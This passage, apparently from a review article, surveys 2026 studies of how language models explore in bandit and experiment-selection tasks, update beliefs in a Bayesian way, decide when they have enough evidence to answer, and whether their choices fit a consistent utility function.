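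The trained models did about as well on average as UCB and Thompson sampling, even with six times as many pulls as in training. But they were more likely than the original models to abandon the best arm early and never return. Models rewarded for copying UCB often beat it by exploring less.

Chen and colleagues treat this greediness as a hidden weakness, and it is one for someone who cares about the worst case. It is also roughly what one would expect from Ortega and colleagues' argument, because the training rewarded average performance over 50 pulls, and a Bayes-optimal agent with a limited horizon should sometimes give up on an arm after bad luck. Chen and colleagues compared their models with standard algorithms rather than with the exact Bayes-optimal policy, so it isn't clear how much of the greediness was a mistake.

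### How language models explore without special training

Most language models get no training on a chosen distribution of bandits, so the meta-learning argument makes no direct prediction about how they explore.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the model could see both helpers' records. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and use it almost exclusively, and in many runs it was the worse one. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, more reliably favoured the better helper.

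The two helpers are hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions each, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore also settle on the worse helper in some runs. The models' early commitment is better evidence of a fault than their choice of the worse helper, because a few answers give almost no information about which helper is better.

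The names of the options also matter. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit whose arms always paid 75, 50 and 25. They labelled the arms with random strings, with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in the right order, or with the same words but "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. UCB, which ignores labels, scored 0.15.

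| Model | Correct labels | Random labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Gemini was much harder to mislead here, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it recommended clothes and the descriptions of the best and worst items were swapped. A warning that labels might be misleading usually lowered regret when the labels were wrong and raised it when they were right. Each condition had ten runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

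Austin and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a departure from reward-driven choice. That is too strict, because an agent with a sensible prior would treat the label "Highest" as evidence. But a sensible prior can't easily explain the regret of 0.79. Since the payouts didn't vary, pulling each arm once would have revealed the best one. Only an agent almost certain that the labels were right should have skipped that test, and it would be stuck in the same way as an agent with the dogmatic priors of the previous section.

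The same study found that models explored more when the arms paid −25, −50 and −75. Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change which arm is best, but it can change what an agent infers from its first pull. An agent that expects payouts near zero should expect untried arms to pay more than an arm that paid −50 and less than one that paid 50, so a Bayesian with that prior could also explore more when rewards are negative.

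### Using evidence and gathering it

A bandit task tests both how well an agent interprets its results and how well it decides what to try next. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates these skills with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, when some buttons may be temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing by themselves.

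Each button starts with a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. A red result raises its probability to 0.375, and a green result lowers it to 0.0625. Guiomar and colleagues used dynamic programming to show that the best strategy is always to press the available button with the highest probability and to name the most probable button at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. People averaged about 61 per cent, and the best language models did about as well.

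To find out why players lost games, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the correct conclusion from that player's button presses. The gap between this rate and 67.8 per cent is due to poor choices of button, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual win rate is due to poor conclusions.

| | Loss from choosing buttons | Loss from drawing conclusions |
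|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Language models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Across eight models, writing a long chain of thought before answering (extended reasoning) cut the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. A model can therefore follow Bayes's rule closely when judging evidence and still be worse than people at collecting it.

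Guiomar and colleagues could also predict which button one model, gpt-oss-20b, would choose from its internal activations. In one example game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A. With high reasoning effort, the activations moved from the region associated with C to the region associated with A shortly after the evidence switched. With low effort, they stayed near C. This is consistent with a model that tracks the evidence internally, but it is only a correlation, because Guiomar and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the choices changed. Activations that encode a choice also need not encode the posterior behind it.

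### Choosing experiments in biochemistry

The gap between judging evidence and collecting it also appears in a more realistic setting. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) to choose experiments, such as which protein variants or reaction conditions to test. On each of seven datasets with known results, a model chose ten batches of 3 to 10 experiments, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next.

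The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets but not on average. Telling them the real chemistry instead of presenting the task as an abstract puzzle helped about as much as one extra batch of data, though the uncertainty range included no benefit.

Akke and colleagues then tested how the models updated their beliefs. A Bayesian agent can't expect its belief to rise or fall on average, because it would already have made that change. An agent might raise its probability that a slot machine is good from 0.5 to 0.9 after one payout, when the evidence supports 0.75. If it later learns the truth, its probability will go to 1 in three-quarters of cases and to 0 in the rest, an average fall of 0.15. It is therefore a sign of overreaction if high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. All five models showed this pattern after the researchers corrected for noise in measuring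 their beliefs. An AI judge had extracted the beliefs from the models' written reasoning, but these beliefs agreed fairly well with the experiments the models chose.

The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces. However, the strength of the intention to explore expressed in a trace did not correlate with how rare the chosen experiments were or how far they were from earlier ones, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The models clustered their choices around experiments already listed in the prompt. Explicit instructions to explore did not change their behaviour.

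Access to a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. When the researchers also removed the list of past experiments from the prompt, so that the model could learn from the results only through the tool, it favoured uncertain options about as much as Thompson sampling does. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but lack the competence. The result without the list supports the claim about competence, but the claim about intent assumes that the models' written reasoning reflects how they made their choices, which is not always true of such text.

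Akke and colleagues note that their findings are consistent with earlier reports on GPT-4 and Gemma 2 in bandit problems. Poor exploration has therefore persisted in newer models on hard tasks, even though a small recent model such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite can match UCB on an easy bandit. Developers have since released models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and these results may not apply to them.

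### Answering against a stated belief

An agent can also hold a reasonable belief and then ignore it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) studies agents that must decide when they have seen enough to answer. In one task, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups one at a time before naming one. Before each action, the agent writes down the answers it considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4".

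The researchers told three vision-language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. The models often answered while their own list of possible answers still had more than one entry. They did this on 3 to 68 per cent of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and the list had more than one entry, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

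Sin and colleagues' remedy relies on the simulator being programmed with the rules of its task. It can therefore list every possible hidden answer and calculate the exact posterior by Bayes's rule after each observation. In these tasks the observations involve no chance, so the simulator only has to rule out the possibilities that contradict what the agent has seen. If cups 1 and 3 are empty, cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of 1/2 of hiding the object.

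A "teacher" policy that looks a few steps ahead turns the posterior into a reward. It values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, with a small discount for time, and a further step by the expected value of the position it leads to. It also lowers the value of answering where the agent's own answers have been unreliable. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of taking that action, shifted so that the best action scores about 0. With two cups left, lifting either one scores 0 and naming either one scores −7.42, whether or not the guess is right. This means the teacher is about 1,700 times as likely to lift a given cup as to name it. Training samples several possible turns from the same position and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward never depends on the line in which the agent states its belief.

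An ordinary reward for correct final answers should in theory favour the same behaviour, because a guess between two cups is right only half the time. This is the meta-learning argument again, and it applies to the best policy, not to how quickly training finds it. In a short training run, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search, and the agent learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails. Under this reward, the two standard algorithms that Sin and colleagues tried lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 percentage points, while the posterior reward raised it by 17.1 points.

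The table gives averages over the three models. HiddenGames consists of new instances of the training tasks. The models were not trained on Pro-Worlds (visual puzzles) or RoboQuest (simulated kitchen tasks). Evidence counts as sufficient when the most likely answer has a posterior probability of at least 0.95 or, in RoboQuest, when the agent has seen everything the task requires.

| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
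|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before training | 25% | 17% | 35% |
| Correct answers after training | 39% | 30% | 59% |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, after | 51% | 12% | 74% |

After training, the agents answered on only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of turns when the evidence was insufficient and their stated belief was still open. Their stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate than the untrained model's, and each step added about as much evidence. In HiddenGames, answering with more evidence added 26.7 points to accuracy, while slightly worse use of the same evidence took away 8.5. Training had mainly taught the agents to act on their stated beliefs. Rewarding the accuracy of those beliefs instead of the action didn't help, and on RoboQuest it reduced one model's accuracy from 34.0 to 19.7 per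 cent.

The trained agents are still far from Bayes-optimal, whereas the teacher solves 97.5 per cent of HiddenGames and all of Pro-Worlds. The agents also misread decisive evidence more often than before training, partly because they now collect more of it, and in MineSweeper they tend to keep searching after their steps stop revealing anything. The method requires a simulator that encodes the task's rules. All of these results concern behaviour, since the written belief is an output and may differ from what the network represents internally.

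Sin and colleagues contrast their method with the Bayesian teaching of Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), who fine-tune a language model to imitate a Bayesian assistant. Imitation trains the model on a good reasoner's choices, whereas the posterior reward scores the model's own choices, including the choice to stop. In Sin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to copy the teacher's actions from successful games gained 2.4 points on average. That comparison favours the posterior reward, but they did not test Bayesian teaching itself.

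### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the utility side of the standard model in *Sparks of Rationality* by giving language models questions based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned in text before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. The researchers then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it chose between a sure amount and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payout exceeded the sure amount. It treated money as having constant marginal utility and, unlike people, showed little aversion to losses.

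The model also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance to one with unknown odds. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, but this preference alone doesn't violate Savage's postulates, because the model might assign the unknown bet a chance below 50 per cent. Ellsberg used a second pair of bets to rule out that explanation. When prompted to feel mild fear, models refused every gamble, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function.

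Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), tested whether a model has a consistent ranking of outcomes in general. They presented outcomes in pairs, asked which the model preferred, and fitted a score to each outcome. They assumed that random noise is added to both scores at each choice and that the model picks the outcome with the higher total. They found that such scores fitted the choices of more capable models better, and concluded that coherent values emerge as models improve.

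Newer models show the same consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on four subjects such as animals and policies. The scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that Mazeika and colleagues measured only what models say they prefer. It examined models' choices between real tasks instead, and again found that more capable models were more coherent.

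A good fit of this kind supports only part of expected utility theory. Predicting choices between pairs of certain outcomes requires only a ranking, but expected utility also requires independence, an axiom about preferences between lotteries. The method also forces the model to pick one option from each pair, so it can't detect the preferential gaps discussed in the dispute over completeness.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges even the single ranking. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus normally distributed noise, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in most trials only by sampling chance. The cycles it reports have more structure than such noise would produce, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same, and several rankings predicted the choices better than one. This is compatible with 94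 per cent accuracy, since one ranking can predict most pairs correctly and still be systematically wrong about the rest.

Numerical judgements are a harder test than choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they are weak evidence of what the models themselves prefer, but the inconsistency matters for any agent that chooses on a user's behalf by maximising a utility estimated from such judgements.

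Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* established that its seven models had stable stated preferences, then tested whether those preferences affected behaviour, and reported a gap between the two. A utility function fitted to a model's answers can therefore describe those answers well but predict its actions poorly.
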